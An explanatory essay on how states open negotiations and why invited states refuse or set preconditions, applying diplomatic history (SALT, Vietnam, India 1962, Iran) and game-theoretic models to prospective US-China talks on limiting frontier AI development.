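# Inviting rival states into negotiations over frontier AI development: preconditions, counter-offers and the failure of talks

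## What an invitation to talks consists of, and who would be invited

An invitation to talks is an offer by one state to open direct talks with an adversary, with or without terms attached. States have made such offers during wars and arms races, and adversaries have often refused them, attached conditions or made a counter-offer. The question of whether to make such an offer has now come up for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United States and China lead in building these models, each regards the technology as central to its rivalry with the other, and neither could expect a limit on development to hold for long if the other stayed outside it. The outcome of an invitation depends in large part on how states come to negotiate at all and on what exactly the invited government has to accept or refuse, which have little to do with AI.

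### From a private sounding to an agreement

Scholars call the period before formal talks prenegotiation, and they disagree about where it starts. Pantev (2000), in *Negotiating in the Balkans*, collects the competing definitions. I. William Zartman, a leading theorist of negotiation, has it begin when a party considers negotiating and lets the other side know, and end when both agree to formal talks or one drops the idea. With the formal talks added, the path has six stages:

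1. Private sounding: one government finds out, by letter, envoy or intermediary, whether the other would consider talking.
2. Public invitation: it says openly that it wants talks, and on what.
3. Reply: the other government accepts, refuses, sets a precondition (something the inviting state must do or accept before talks begin) or makes a counter-offer, which changes the terms, agenda, forum or order of the talks.
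4. Talks about talks: officials settle the agenda, the delegations and the procedure.
5. Formal negotiation over the substance.
6. Agreement.

Pruitt (2015), whose "readiness theory" looks at how willing a single party is to negotiate, holds that exploratory contact takes less readiness than full negotiation. Zartman's list of what prenegotiation does, as Pantev reports it, helps explain why. Before either party has committed itself, both learn how risky talks would be and what they would lose by making concessions, and each can find out whether the other would return a concession or accept it and give nothing back.

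Harold Saunders, an American diplomat who worked on the Arab-Israeli negotiations of the 1970s, thought most negotiation theory started too late. In *The Pre-Negotiation Phase*, Saunders (1984) put two steps before arranging talks: defining the problem and committing to a negotiated settlement. He argued that leaders commit once they judge that the present situation no longer serves them, that a settlement they could live with is available, and that the balance of forces allows a fair one. These two steps can take longer than the negotiation itself. In the Arab-Israeli conflict, he wrote, the parties spent almost 30 of 35 years refusing to recognise or even talk to each other. An invitation may therefore reach a government that has taken neither step, and good drafting is no substitute for them.

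The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the first US-Soviet negotiations to limit nuclear missiles, came about through all six stages, though not neatly. According to a U.S. State Department *Editorial Note*, President Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on 21 January 1967 to propose discussions that would "curb the strategic arms race". Kosygin answered on 27 February that his government was ready "to continue the exchange of views", and only after this reply, on 2 March, did Johnson tell the press. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* records that when the two men met at Glassboro, New Jersey, that June, Johnson complained that three months had passed since the Soviet acceptance with no result. Kosygin had agreed to an exchange of views, but this had not led to the next stage, the meeting of negotiators that Johnson wanted.

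The two governments announced in July 1968 that they would hold talks. Seven weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and FAS's *SALT 1* says this postponed the talks indefinitely. They opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, 34 months after Johnson's letter, and the White House and the Kremlin had billed the meeting as "preliminary discussion", according to Russian Life (2007). The first agreement came in May 1972, about 30 months after the opening. The longer wait before the talks fits Saunders's claim about which part takes longer, but only loosely, since some 15 of the 34 months fell after an invasion that had nothing to do with missiles.

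### The parts of an invitation

Any invitation to talks has a subject, participants, terms, a channel, a deadline and some expectation of what will follow a refusal. The inviting state can leave several of these unspecified, and its omissions also matter.

In 1967 Johnson proposed to discuss the strategic arms race as a whole. By May 1968, according to another U.S. State Department *Editorial Note*, he had narrowed the subject to an agreement "to limit strategic offensive and defensive missiles". When the subject is narrow, the invited state knows what it will not have to discuss. Janice Gross Stein, whose case studies Pantev summarises, found that even a rough agenda reduced uncertainty by establishing what would not be discussed. Saunders went further and argued that the parties first need some common definition of the problem. William Ury, a negotiation specialist, objected in the same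 volume that Egypt and Israel made peace because Egypt saw a problem of sovereignty and Israel one of security, so each could have what it cared about most. Ury's example is a good reason not to make a shared definition of the problem a condition for joining talks.

The participants are primarily states (two for SALT, a whole alliance on each side for the talks on conventional forces in Europe), but each government also has internal disagreements to settle. Another contributor to the volume guessed that Ellsworth Bunker, who negotiated over the Panama Canal for the United States, spent 95 percent of his effort on quarrels inside his own government.

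An invitation's terms are what the inviting state demands or promises at the outset. According to the State Department's summary, Johnson's 1967 proposal did not require Moscow to do anything first. A state has an open posture if it will talk directly without requiring the other side to act first.

Deadlines for talks are often tied to public events. Johnson's letter of 2 May 1968 suggested announcing negotiations during a United Nations debate on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Kosygin took seven weeks to reply that he hoped for a more concrete exchange "before long". Johnson wrote back the next day with a fixed date, 1 July, when the treaty would open for signature, and Kosygin accepted within five days. His acceptance cannot be credited to the date alone, because FAS places the first evidence of a change in the Soviet position in the same year.

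Inviting states most often leave out what will happen if the other side refuses. A classroom exercise described in *International Negotiation*, the volume that contains Saunders's chapter, shows why this matters. The seller of a house has instructions to take no less than $300,000, and the buyer can do better elsewhere if the price is above $550,000. Any price in between is better for both of them than walking away. If the seller had another offer of $600,000, they could not agree on a price, however courteous they were. For a state in an arms race, walking away means continuing to race, so the inviting state has to offer something better than what the other state expects from racing.

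### Channels

Diplomats classify channels by who takes part and whether the talks are secret. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that runs such meetings itself, defines Track 1 as official contact between governments, Track 2 as dialogue between non-governmental experts, and Track 1.5 as a mixture in which officials sit with outsiders. Official contact can also be secret, which lets a government receive a refusal privately. HISTORY.com's *SALT I negotiations begin* (2009) recounts that while the SALT delegations met, Henry Kissinger, the US national security adviser, was negotiating separately with the Soviet ambassador. Because experts on Track 2 cannot commit their governments, they can try out ideas that officials cannot yet voice. Governments sometimes take up these ideas later. The Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, for example,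 grew out of unofficial discussions. Official and unofficial talks on AI are already happening in parallel. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that in May 2024, when American and Chinese envoys held their first official talks on AI in Geneva, experts from both countries were meeting unofficially in Thailand.

### A war to stop or a weapon to limit

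Within three weeks in early 1967, Johnson made two very different offers, in the letter to Kosygin about missiles and in a letter to Ho Chi Minh, the leader of North Vietnam, which American aircraft were then bombing. The letter to Ho was delivered in Moscow on 8 February. The chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 3*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, shows that the two sides could not agree on whether the bombing should stop before talks began. Hanoi broadcast that there could be talks only after an unconditional end to US attacks on the North. Washington objected that the broadcast revealed the essence of a confidential message. It offered to discuss mutual de-escalation, or to hold secret talks on a settlement first and find a formula for stopping the bombing afterwards.

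Ceasefire talks tend to stall at that point because people are dying while the parties wait, and because everyone knows what stopping would look like. In arms-control talks the harm lies mostly in the future, and both sides can keep building during the talks. But they have to agree on what to count, and then believe each other's count. Jonathan Dean, who took part in the negotiations on conventional forces in Europe, wrote in *International Negotiation* that the Warsaw Pact presented figures for its own troops only after some years, and that these fell far short of the Western estimate. Soviet secrecy then prevented the detailed comparison that might have explained the gap.

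A race in AI looks much more like the missile case. The two states are not at war, development continues while officials talk, the worst harms are feared but have not happened, and each side hides much of what it has. The comparison is imperfect in two ways. Some damage is already happening, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models in use for cyberattacks. Also, a proposal to halt development now and work out the terms later is similar to a ceasefire. It poses the same difficulty that Hanoi's demand posed for Washington, because the state that stops first does not yet know what it will get in return.

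### The two states and their companies

The bigger difference from missiles is that companies build frontier AI, whereas the two governments in SALT owned every weapon under discussion. In the United States the developers are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and in China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Companies build these models, which worry defence ministries, because they can sell them commercially. The same system writes software, answers customers and drafts contracts, and investors will fund its development in the hope of that income, without a military order.

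A government that signed a limit would therefore have to impose it on firms that had not signed anything. China already has some of the means to do this. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a system of mandatory registration and testing of models, although the rules it lists cover online information, labelling, companion chatbots and AI agents rather than how capable a model may become. The United States is further from being able to impose a limit. President Trump has said that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and a president who wanted to bind the companies would probably need a new law or their consent.

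Both countries' companies depend on chips. Developers train a frontier model by running very large numbers of specialised chips together for weeks or months, and they need more to run experiments and serve customers. Computing power therefore roughly limits what a company can attempt, and it is the input Washington can most easily withhold. US export controls limit China's access to advanced AI chips, the equipment for making them and remote computing. Sheehan notes that Chinese researchers have been highly inventive with far less computing power than their American rivals.

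In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, which The Straits Times calls second-tier in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That month the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent capacity. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s because it wanted to build its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind" in doing so. His estimate is less reliable because he is a party to the dispute. Few people doubt that the United States is ahead in AI overall. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

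### Four things the talks could be about

"Talks on AI" can mean at least four things, which differ greatly in what they would demand of the states involved. The least demanding is an exchange of views, in which officials explain what risks they see and how they test for them. Sheehan argues for roughly this under the name "AI safety in parallel", in which each country keeps building, makes its own systems safer for its own reasons, and learns enough about the other's precautions not to assume the worst. These exchanges could leak some capabilities, because a method of testing for a dangerous ability can come close to a recipe for producing it. Sheehan would accept a little leakage. He thinks Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

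An incident channel is an agreed line for warning the other government of a serious AI accident or attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government alerts the other. They would also give up some secrecy, since a warning about an accident reveals something about the system that caused it. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026, under the Trump administration's preferred term "super intelligence", covers these two subjects.

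Rules of use restrict what a state does with AI that it already has. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said that the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, so its exact terms are unknown. Bessent also said that it had "nothing to do with competition". He was surely right, because a government could keep such a rule and still train a larger model.

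Limits on development could include a ceiling on the computing power that goes into a single model, a pause once models reach some level of ability, or a ban on systems beyond it. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called on Congress, not Beijing, to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Sheehan thinks that mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now, and treats them as a bonus if they come. Limits on development are harder to agree on than the other measures because only they would require a state to hold back its AI development. A state can exchange views, answer an incident line and keep a human in the chain of command while building as fast as before.

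## Why an invited state refuses to talk

A government that has refused to talk may turn down an invitation even when the terms would suit it, because its adversary may conclude from a change of position that it is weaker than it seemed. This is known as the adverse inference. In *The Costs of Conversation* (2019), a book on wartime diplomacy, the political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro argues that before agreeing to direct talks, leaders consider how likely the enemy is to see their agreement as weakness and what it could do in response. An enemy that thinks its opponent is weak can bomb more, bring in allies, or keep fighting in the hope of winning outright. So leaders wait until they have fought well enough to make the inference implausible, or until the enemy has little left to escalate with.

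Mastro studied three Asian wars of the Cold War. Reiter, Parameswaran and colleagues (2019), in *Book Review Roundtable*, see the same fear behind Churchill's refusal to negotiate with Hitler in May and June 1940 and Lincoln's unwillingness to negotiate with the Confederate leadership during much of the American Civil War.

### The decision to open, as a game

In 2023 Mastro and Siegel, in *Talking to the Enemy*, turned the argument into a formal model. Two states, A and B, are at war. A has already declared itself willing to talk, so A stands where the inviting state stands and B is the state it has invited. The game then runs as follows:

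1. B stays closed, in which case the war goes on, or it opens.
2. If B opens, A makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide whatever they are fighting over.
3. B accepts and the war ends, or B rejects the offer and fights on.

The thing at stake is worth 1. A would win the war with probability p, and fighting does c_A of harm to A and c_B to B. Fighting on is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A does not know c_B, only the range it could lie in and how likely each value is. This uncertainty makes opening informative, since B has more reason to want a settlement when c_B is high. Opening may also harm B by making it look weak, and κ stands for that harm.

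Under Proposition 1, if the cost of talking, κ, is zero, versions of B with high war costs agree to talk and versions with low war costs refuse. If κ is above zero, no version agrees to talk unless some would bear that cost and then accept any offer at all.

A made-up example helps show why. Suppose A would win with probability 0.5, the war costs A 0.1, and B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.3. Fighting on is then worth 0.4 to A. When opening talks is free, A does best by offering B 0.4 and keeping 0.6. Two-thirds of the possible versions of B, those with a cost of 0.1 or more, accept this. A could win over more of them by offering 0.45, or keep more for itself by offering 0.35, but either way it would average 0.525 instead of 0.533. Versions of B with costs below 0.1 would reject the offer, so they never open talks.

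| B's war cost | Value to B of fighting on | Value to B of talks, if opening is free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | stays closed |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Now suppose opening talks costs B 0.01. The version of B with a war cost of 0.1 would get 0.4 from the deal, leaving it with 0.39. Fighting gives it 0.4, so it refuses to talk, as does every version with a war cost below 0.11. A can work out that any B that opens talks has a war cost of at least 0.11, so it has no reason to offer more than 0.39. The 0.11 version would then end with 0.38, less than the 0.39 it gets from fighting, so it refuses too. A lowers its offer again, more versions of B refuse, and this continues until even the version with a war cost of 0.3 stays away. That version gets 0.2 from fighting, whereas it would have got 0.4 if opening talks had been free.

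Real diplomacy is more forgiving than this model, in which the unravelling is so complete because A makes a single final offer and can push the most reluctant participant down to exactly what it would get from fighting. Mastro and Siegel also solved a version in which B has all the bargaining power, and there B stops opening talks only once κ passes some threshold. In the example, B would then ask for 0.6, because A expects only 0.4 from fighting, and every version of B would open talks as long as κ was below 0.1. Someone drafting an invitation should probably pay more attention to this result than to the unravelling, because an invited state can put up with looking a little weak if it expects a real say over the terms.

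### When opening brings escalation

The second model replaces κ, which is just a number in the first, with an action by A. After B has opened or stayed closed, A can incur a cost to try to raise its chance of winning. This works only if B lacks resilience, by which Mastro and Siegel mean the ability to keep fighting effectively under heavier pressure. If two states each lose 20 aircraft, the one with factories or allies to replace them suffers less. Resilience differs from power, since insurgents can be weak but very resilient, and from resolve, since a government can be determined to fight on but lack the means.

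A will escalate if

(chance that B is not resilient) × (gain in A's chance of winning) > cost of escalating.

Suppose escalation would raise A's chance of winning by 0.2 if B lacks resilience, but would lower A's payoff by 0.09 either way. If A thinks there is a 0.4 chance that B lacks resilience, the expected gain is 0.08 and A does not escalate. If A's estimate rises to 0.5, above the threshold of 0.45, the expected gain is 0.10 and A escalates.

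B's willingness to talk can by itself raise A's estimate of the chance that B lacks resilience. In the model, states with high war costs are less likely to be resilient. Suppose the chance that B lacks resilience rises steadily from 0.1 when B has no war costs to 0.7 when its cost is 0.3. The average over all versions of B is 0.4. If only those with costs of 0.1 or more agree to talk, the average among them is 0.5. That increase is enough to bring on an escalation that cuts a vulnerable B's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.3.

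Resilient states need not worry about this, and they open to talks if the war hurts them enough. Proposition 2 gives vulnerable states two routes to talks. Either A expects to lose too much by escalating, given what it believes, so that opening is safe, or A will escalate anyway. The second route depends on a display of resilience that B can make before choosing its posture, which does no harm to a resilient state but considerable harm to a vulnerable one. If bluffing would hurt a vulnerable B at least as much as escalation would (0.2 in the example), only resilient states make the display. A can then tell which states are vulnerable and escalates against them whether they talk or not. Staying closed no longer protects them, so those that the war hurts enough have no reason not to talk. Mastro and Siegel suggest that this may be why talks began within a month or two in seven wars since 1945,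 including the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 and the Kargil War of 1999.

### Refusals in practice

By Mastro and Siegel's count, the two sides never held talks in almost 60 percent of interstate wars since the Second World War, and in about half of those wars both sides refused. James Fearon, whose 1995 model of war they extended, thinks the pattern is real and finds that Eric Min's data on wars since 1816 roughly support it. His assessment appears in *Roundtable XII-6* (Goldstein, Fearon and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Mastro's book. The count shows that refusal is common, but explaining it requires looking at what leaders told each other in private.

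North Vietnam is the best-documented case. In the three years from early 1965, the United States made more than 2,000 attempts to open talks, and Hanoi ignored or rejected them all. In public, it insisted on its Four Points, which included an American withdrawal, and on an unconditional end to the bombing. Johnson's approach to Ho Chi Minh in February 1967 had failed over the bombing demand. In private, Hanoi's leaders had expected from the start of the war that they would eventually negotiate, and they discussed when to do so, according to the captured documents and later interviews that Mastro and Siegel draw on. The premier said that Hanoi could not take a position that Washington might understand as "a sign of weakness". General Vo Nguyen Giap's first principle was to answer no offer made during a bombing pause, because a reply might suggest that the bombing had worked.

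The North Vietnamese had good reason to worry that agreeing to talks in 1966 would look like proof that American military pressure was working. American ground forces in Vietnam grew from 16,300 at the end of 1963 to over 400,000 at the end of 1966, and Washington could still send more. Even those in the United States who favoured diplomacy wanted to combine it with military pressure. American officials had earlier applied similar reasoning to their own position. In August 1964 McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, wrote that the United States could accept a conference on Vietnam only after it had established "a clear pattern of pressure" on the North.

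On 30 January 1968 communist forces attacked 36 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals in the Tet Offensive. The offensive failed militarily, and the popular uprisings that Hanoi had hoped for did not happen. But its scale shocked the American public and its leaders, who had been saying publicly that the enemy was nearly finished. Johnson turned down a request for 206,000 more troops. On 31 March he stopped the bombing north of the twentieth parallel, offered talks and announced that he would not run again. Hanoi agreed to talk three days later, although Washington had met neither its Four Points nor its demand for a complete bombing halt. Mastro and Siegel report that American diplomats and military leaders in Washington and Vietnam, when asked, all said that weakness had not brought Hanoi to the talks.

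This sequence fits the theory, but it would fit other explanations too. Hanoi agreed to talks only days after Johnson gave it part of what it wanted, although it had already shown its resilience in the Tet offensive two months earlier. Mastro and Siegel treat Johnson's speech as a determining factor, arguing that it confirmed that the United States would not escalate further. But the speech also suggested that Hanoi had more to gain from talks than before, and the timing alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. The documents from 1966 and 1967 are better evidence, because in them Hanoi's leaders give the fear of looking weak as a reason for waiting.

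Johnson's earlier bombing pauses were supposed to let Hanoi enter talks without losing face. Commentators at the time blamed their failure on misunderstandings or on the pauses being too short. In Mastro and Siegel's view, the pauses could hardly have worked, because pausing an attack does not change what the attacker will conclude if its opponent then agrees to talk.

India refused to negotiate in 1962 while it was losing badly. China attacked along the disputed Himalayan border on 20 October and halted four days later to allow talks without preconditions. Jawaharlal Nehru's government refused to talk until Chinese forces returned to their prewar positions. China resumed its offensive on 16 November, routed the Indian army again, declared a ceasefire on 20 November and then withdrew. John Gill, writing with Reiter and colleagues, thinks Nehru was probably stalling until foreign help arrived,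 since he had written to President Kennedy on 19 November asking for extensive assistance.

China could offer talks because it had judged before attacking that India had little ability to escalate. It later returned the territory it had seized in the north-east, itemised the equipment it had captured and sent home some 4,000 prisoners. According to Mastro and Siegel, this generosity made the ceasefire degrading for India, which kept its preconditions. They add, with some caution about India in particular, that certain states in their model would do better if every state had to be open to talks, because nobody could then infer anything from a state's openness.

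### Other reasons to refuse

In I. William Zartman's "ripeness theory", restated in *Ripeness revisited* (2007), parties become willing to negotiate when they perceive a mutually hurting stalemate and a way out. The stalemate pushes them into talks because both are suffering and neither can win by escalating without unacceptable losses. The way out draws them towards a solution, which the negotiators then have to turn into something both sides positively want. Zartman associates the stalemate with an impending or narrowly avoided catastrophe.

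The two theories imply nearly opposite advice for an inviting state. More pressure should help if pain brings the other side to the table, but it will keep that side away if it is afraid of seeming to give in. In a review with the same title as Mastro's book, *The Costs of Conversation*, Min (2020) regretted that she had not tested her thesis against ripeness, though he expected hers to do better. Mastro's own cases allow a rough comparison. April 1968 fits both theories, since by then each side was suffering and neither could see an easy way to win. China's offers in 1962 are harder to explain with Zartman's theory, because China was winning and hardly suffering. India's refusal fits both theories, for different reasons.

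Robert Trager, another of the reviewers in Goldstein and colleagues, cites the Crimean War as evidence against Mastro's theory. British and French victories, along with Austrian pressure, forced Russia to negotiate a peace that it intended to overturn as soon as it recovered. Mastro answers that leaders weigh different things when deciding whether to talk than when deciding whether to settle, so escalation could make talks less likely to begin but more likely to succeed once they have begun. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers have to work out which decision the pressure affected in each war.

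A party may avoid talks for reasons that have little to do with the adversary's next move. Kaplow's *The Negotiation Calculus* finds support for three such reasons in civil wars: talks would alienate the party's foreign backers or its own supporters, they would give its opponent legitimacy or signal weakness to other groups that might make demands, or it cannot identify a reliable partner to negotiate with. Kalin and Abduljaber (2020) extended the test to negotiation attempts in civil conflicts from 1989 to 2008. They found that military stalemate and rebel control of territory mattered, roughly as Zartman would expect, but that the drawbacks of talking mattered too. This is a reason to combine Zartman's and Kaplow's accounts. However, the evidence comes from conflicts between governments and rebels, and two nuclear powers that recognise each other are unlikely to worry about legitimacy in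 quite the same way.

Fearon raises what may be the hardest objection, that some states refuse to talk because they do not want a compromise. They may be aiming at total victory, or may think the enemy's leaders would break any agreement, as the Bush administration thought of Saddam Hussein. Such a state would refuse even if talking did it no harm. Mastro replies that one would still have to explain why it does not try talking, given how expensive war is and how much it could learn by probing the other side's position. She also regards extreme public demands as a way of looking tough during the fighting, which states drop once talking has become safe, as Hanoi did in April 1968. But her answer works less well where distrust is the real obstacle, because the invited state cannot make its adversary more trustworthy by showing strength.

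Todd Hall suggests that a state would accept some risk of looking weak if the invitation promised enough. Mastro agrees in theory but says she found no case of this. In the diplomatic exchanges she read, states did not trade settlement offers before they met and discussed only whether to talk. But if inviting states seldom offered anything valuable, we cannot learn from the record how an invited state would respond to a more valuable offer.

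Dan Reiter wonders whether agreeing to talk really conveys weakness or whether this is "the diplomatic equivalent of an urban myth". He suggests that historians look at what states conclude when an adversary proposes talks, and that social scientists test the question in the laboratory. Mastro's evidence is mostly about the states that feared looking weak, and much less about the states that might have judged them weak. A government that fears looking weak will refuse talks whether or not the fear is justified. The inviting state has more reason to care whether it is justified, because reassurance might overcome a mistaken fear but not a correct one.

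Kristopher Ramsay points out that talking can signal weakness only if states usually start out unwilling to talk. If every state were always willing, nobody could infer anything from it. Mastro likes this idea and recommends that the United States declare itself ready to talk to any adversary from the first day of a war, though she sees a risk that China would conclude that Washington was unwilling to make sacrifices for its allies. Roberts and Ahram (2020), in *How Can Negotiations Bring Wars to an End?*, suggest secret back channels, like the hotel-room talks between Indian and Pakistani envoys in the 2000s. Secrecy hides a government's willingness to talk from its own public, but hides less from the adversary taking part in the talks. Using an intermediary at least allows each government to deny that the contact meant anything.

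A state could also attend talks and still avoid making any serious offer, because of what Fearon describes as a "ratchet effect". A state that agrees to one demand shows that it will give way at least that far, and since no court can hold the other side to the bargain, the other side may ask for more.

### From a war to a technology race

Mastro limits her argument to wars. She writes that the actual use of force makes agreeing to talk look like giving in, whereas states in a crisis decide under the threat of force. Patricia Kim, in Reiter and colleagues, thinks the fear of looking weak is universal and sees it in the American trade war with China and in nuclear talks with North Korea. Mastro responded that domestic politics probably matters more the closer states are to peace. Applying the model to AI is therefore an extrapolation, and the numbers that follow are again only illustrations.

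In the AI race, A is the United States and B is China. Fighting on means continuing the race, and winning means gaining a decisive lead. Washington can escalate by speeding up its own development or by tightening chip controls. China is resilient if it can keep building frontier models with its own chips and more efficient methods. If Beijing agreed to discuss limits on development, American officials might take this as a sign that the controls were hurting China. If their estimate of China's vulnerability then rose from 0.4 to 0.5, as in the earlier example, they would tighten the controls. Chinese officials who expected this would refuse to talk, or would first try to show that they could do without American chips. China's small orders for the H200 may be partly meant to show this. If so, Bessent's claim that China is many years behind in making its own chips implies that he does not believe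 the signal.

Since the two governments already talk about AI, another meeting reveals little, but the proposed subject could reveal more. A government can discuss incidents without slowing down, so asking to discuss a ceiling on training reveals much more. Washington's actions after a meeting would also affect later invitations. *Battles and Bargains* (2021) argues that parties to civil wars see escalation straight after negotiations as a sign of bad faith. The Commerce Department extended its chip rules in November 2026, the same month as Trump's meeting with Xi. A Chinese official who already suspected that talks invite pressure could easily connect the two, although the timing does not show that the meeting led to the new rules.

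The costs of negotiating that Kaplow describes apply in part to AI talks. A government that agreed to discuss limits might alienate its own AI companies and their investors, even if its rival inferred nothing from its willingness to talk.

The model fits an AI race least well in how it treats the stakes. A and B divide a fixed prize, and each bears its own costs of fighting. But an AI catastrophe, such as the loss of control over a very capable system, could hurt both countries whichever was ahead. Suppose that racing carries an expected loss of 0.05 for each side and that an agreement would remove it. In the first example, A's best offer is still 0.4, but now every version of B with a racing cost of 0.05 or more accepts it, which is five-sixths of them instead of two-thirds. Because more versions of B are willing to come to talks, A learns less from B's decision to come. A's estimate that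 B lacks resilience rises only from 0.4 to 0.45. At 0.45, the expected gain from escalating is 0.09, which equals the cost of escalating, so A has nothing to gain from it.

A shared danger also makes speeding up a less attractive form of escalation. Suppose speeding up would add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, which A counts as a loss of 2, or twice the value of the prize. This reduces A's expected payoff by a further 0.02, bringing the total loss from speeding up to 0.11, and A would not do it even if A put the chance that B was vulnerable at 0.5. Tightening chip controls brings no such added loss. American officials could even regard it as a safety measure, since it slows one of the two rivals. So if both governments fear a catastrophe, they might be discouraged from speeding up, but the invited state would still be exposed to tighter chip controls, the form of escalation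 that China has most reason to expect.

These gains depend on both governments taking the danger seriously. If only B believes in it, only B takes the expected loss into account, and A can push B harder if it knows B is frightened. In the example, A's best offer then falls from 0.4 to 0.375.

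## Preconditions: what they are for, and when they are met, dropped or moved into the talks

A government that does not want to look weak can refuse talks outright or set a precondition, agreeing to talk only once the other side has done something. Mastro and Siegel treat the two replies as much the same, because a state that sets preconditions is in practice closed to talks until the other side meets them. But with a precondition, the other side knows what would change the answer. The other side can then comply, hold out until the demand lapses, or try to get the demand onto the agenda.

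Many preconditions require the other side to halt some activity, as Hanoi did when it demanded an end to the bombing. Malhotra (2009), in *Without Conditions*, an essay on negotiating with enemies, thinks an end to violence is perhaps the most common demand. Other preconditions require the adversary to accept a principle, such as another state's right to exist. A government can also set conditions on who takes part, by insisting on several countries instead of two or by refusing to talk with any group that has ties to terrorists. Or it can demand that the other side change its rules or decisions, as the Soviet Union did in 1979 when it refused to discuss missiles in Europe unless NATO gave up a planned deployment. A demand that Washington lift its chip export controls before AI talks would also fall into this category.

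Two demands of the same kind can differ greatly in how much the other side must concede. The Palestine Liberation Organization largely conceded simple recognition of Israel in the Oslo negotiations of 1993. In 2009 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, seemed to ask the Palestinians to recognise Israel as a Jewish state before talks on a final settlement. Malhotra considers this demand much harder to accept, because most Palestinians believed such recognition would weaken their demand for a right of return for refugees.

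### What a government gains by setting one

Governments often set preconditions to find out whether the other side is serious. As US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice announced that Washington would join talks with Iran if it stopped enriching uranium, and said it was "time to know whether Iran is serious about negotiation or not" (*Press Conference on Iran*, 2006). Such a test works only if a serious government would find the demand worth meeting and a stalling one would not. In a made-up example, a serious government expects to gain 10 units of benefit from talks, and one that only wants to buy time expects to gain 3. If meeting the demand does 5 units of harm, only the serious government will comply. If it does 2 units, both will comply, and if it does 12, both will refuse. Refusing the harshest demand is therefore no evidence of bad faith, although the state that made the demand will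 be tempted to treat it as such.

A precondition can also protect the state that sets it against the adverse inference. If the other side has to give something first, it is harder to claim that the state setting the condition entered talks out of weakness. But the other side then has to make a visible concession before it has received anything, and it may be just as afraid of looking weak.

Leaders also set preconditions because of opinion at home. Byman (2016), writing about talks with insurgents, says leaders worry that an adversary will embarrass them by refusing, or that their own side will think them soft. He finds that they therefore often begin with public declarations or press interviews, as Charles de Gaulle's government did with the Algerian rebels. Malhotra adds that politicians who support talks but fear how voters will react can present a met precondition as an early win.

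The same demand also suits a politician who opposes talks, because an unmet precondition is a ready excuse for not holding them. Outsiders can seldom be sure of the motive. It is probably a good sign if the government says exactly what would meet its demand, and a better one if it starts talks promptly once the demand is met.

Malhotra proposes two tests for a precondition: whether the other side can meet it, and whether it can do so without losing significant bargaining power. Sri Lanka's demand that the Tamil Tigers stop fighting during talks passed both, since the Tigers controlled the violence and could resume it if the talks failed. Israel's demand that the Palestinian Authority end all attacks failed the first, because Hamas was responsible for much of the violence and did not take orders from the Authority. Hamas could therefore block the talks. If Washington refused to discuss AI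 until cyberattacks from China stopped, any hacking group there could block talks in a similar way.

### Iran: the halt that became an agenda item

Iran had already met Rice's condition once. Kerr's *U.S. Offers Iran Direct Talks* recounts that Iran suspended enrichment in late 2004 before negotiating with Britain, France and Germany, and that those talks ended when it restarted its uranium-conversion plant in August 2005. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 and can produce fuel for power stations or, at higher levels, material for bombs. Iran had also approached Washington in the spring of 2003 with a detailed proposal for negotiations, which the Bush administration did not take up.

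Tehran's first response to Rice's offer of 31 May 2006 was to call it "propaganda". The foreign minister then said that Iran would talk but would not give up enrichment, according to Democracy Now!'s *US offers negotiations if Iran suspends nuclear enrichment*. On 6 June the United States and five other powers delivered a package of incentives that included help with a nuclear reactor and a guaranteed supply of fuel. On the same day, Iran began feeding uranium gas into a linked set of 164 centrifuges, as inspectors recorded in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006). (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency.)

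Iran formally replied on 22 August. Its chief negotiator, Ali Larijani, said Iran was willing to negotiate on every part of the package, but it reportedly did not agree to suspend enrichment, according to Kerr in *Iran Rejects Security Council Demand*. A European diplomat quoted in Dawn's *Tehran replies without sign of freezing* was more hopeful, saying that Iran had ruled out a freeze before talks but might accept one during them.

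Washington could learn very little about Iran's sincerity from the demand for a complete halt. A former European diplomat told Kerr that, according to an Iranian official, Iran's supreme leader had agreed in the spring of 2005 to a limit of 164 centrifuges. Gary Samore, who had worked on the National Security Council under President Clinton, believed instead that Iran was set on industrial-scale enrichment and that its officials privately wanted the ability to develop a bomb. A government willing to accept the limit and one set on industrial-scale enrichment would both have refused a complete halt as a condition for meeting. Washington might have been able to distinguish between them by offering to discuss a cap of 164, though the evidence that Iran would have accepted one is second-hand.

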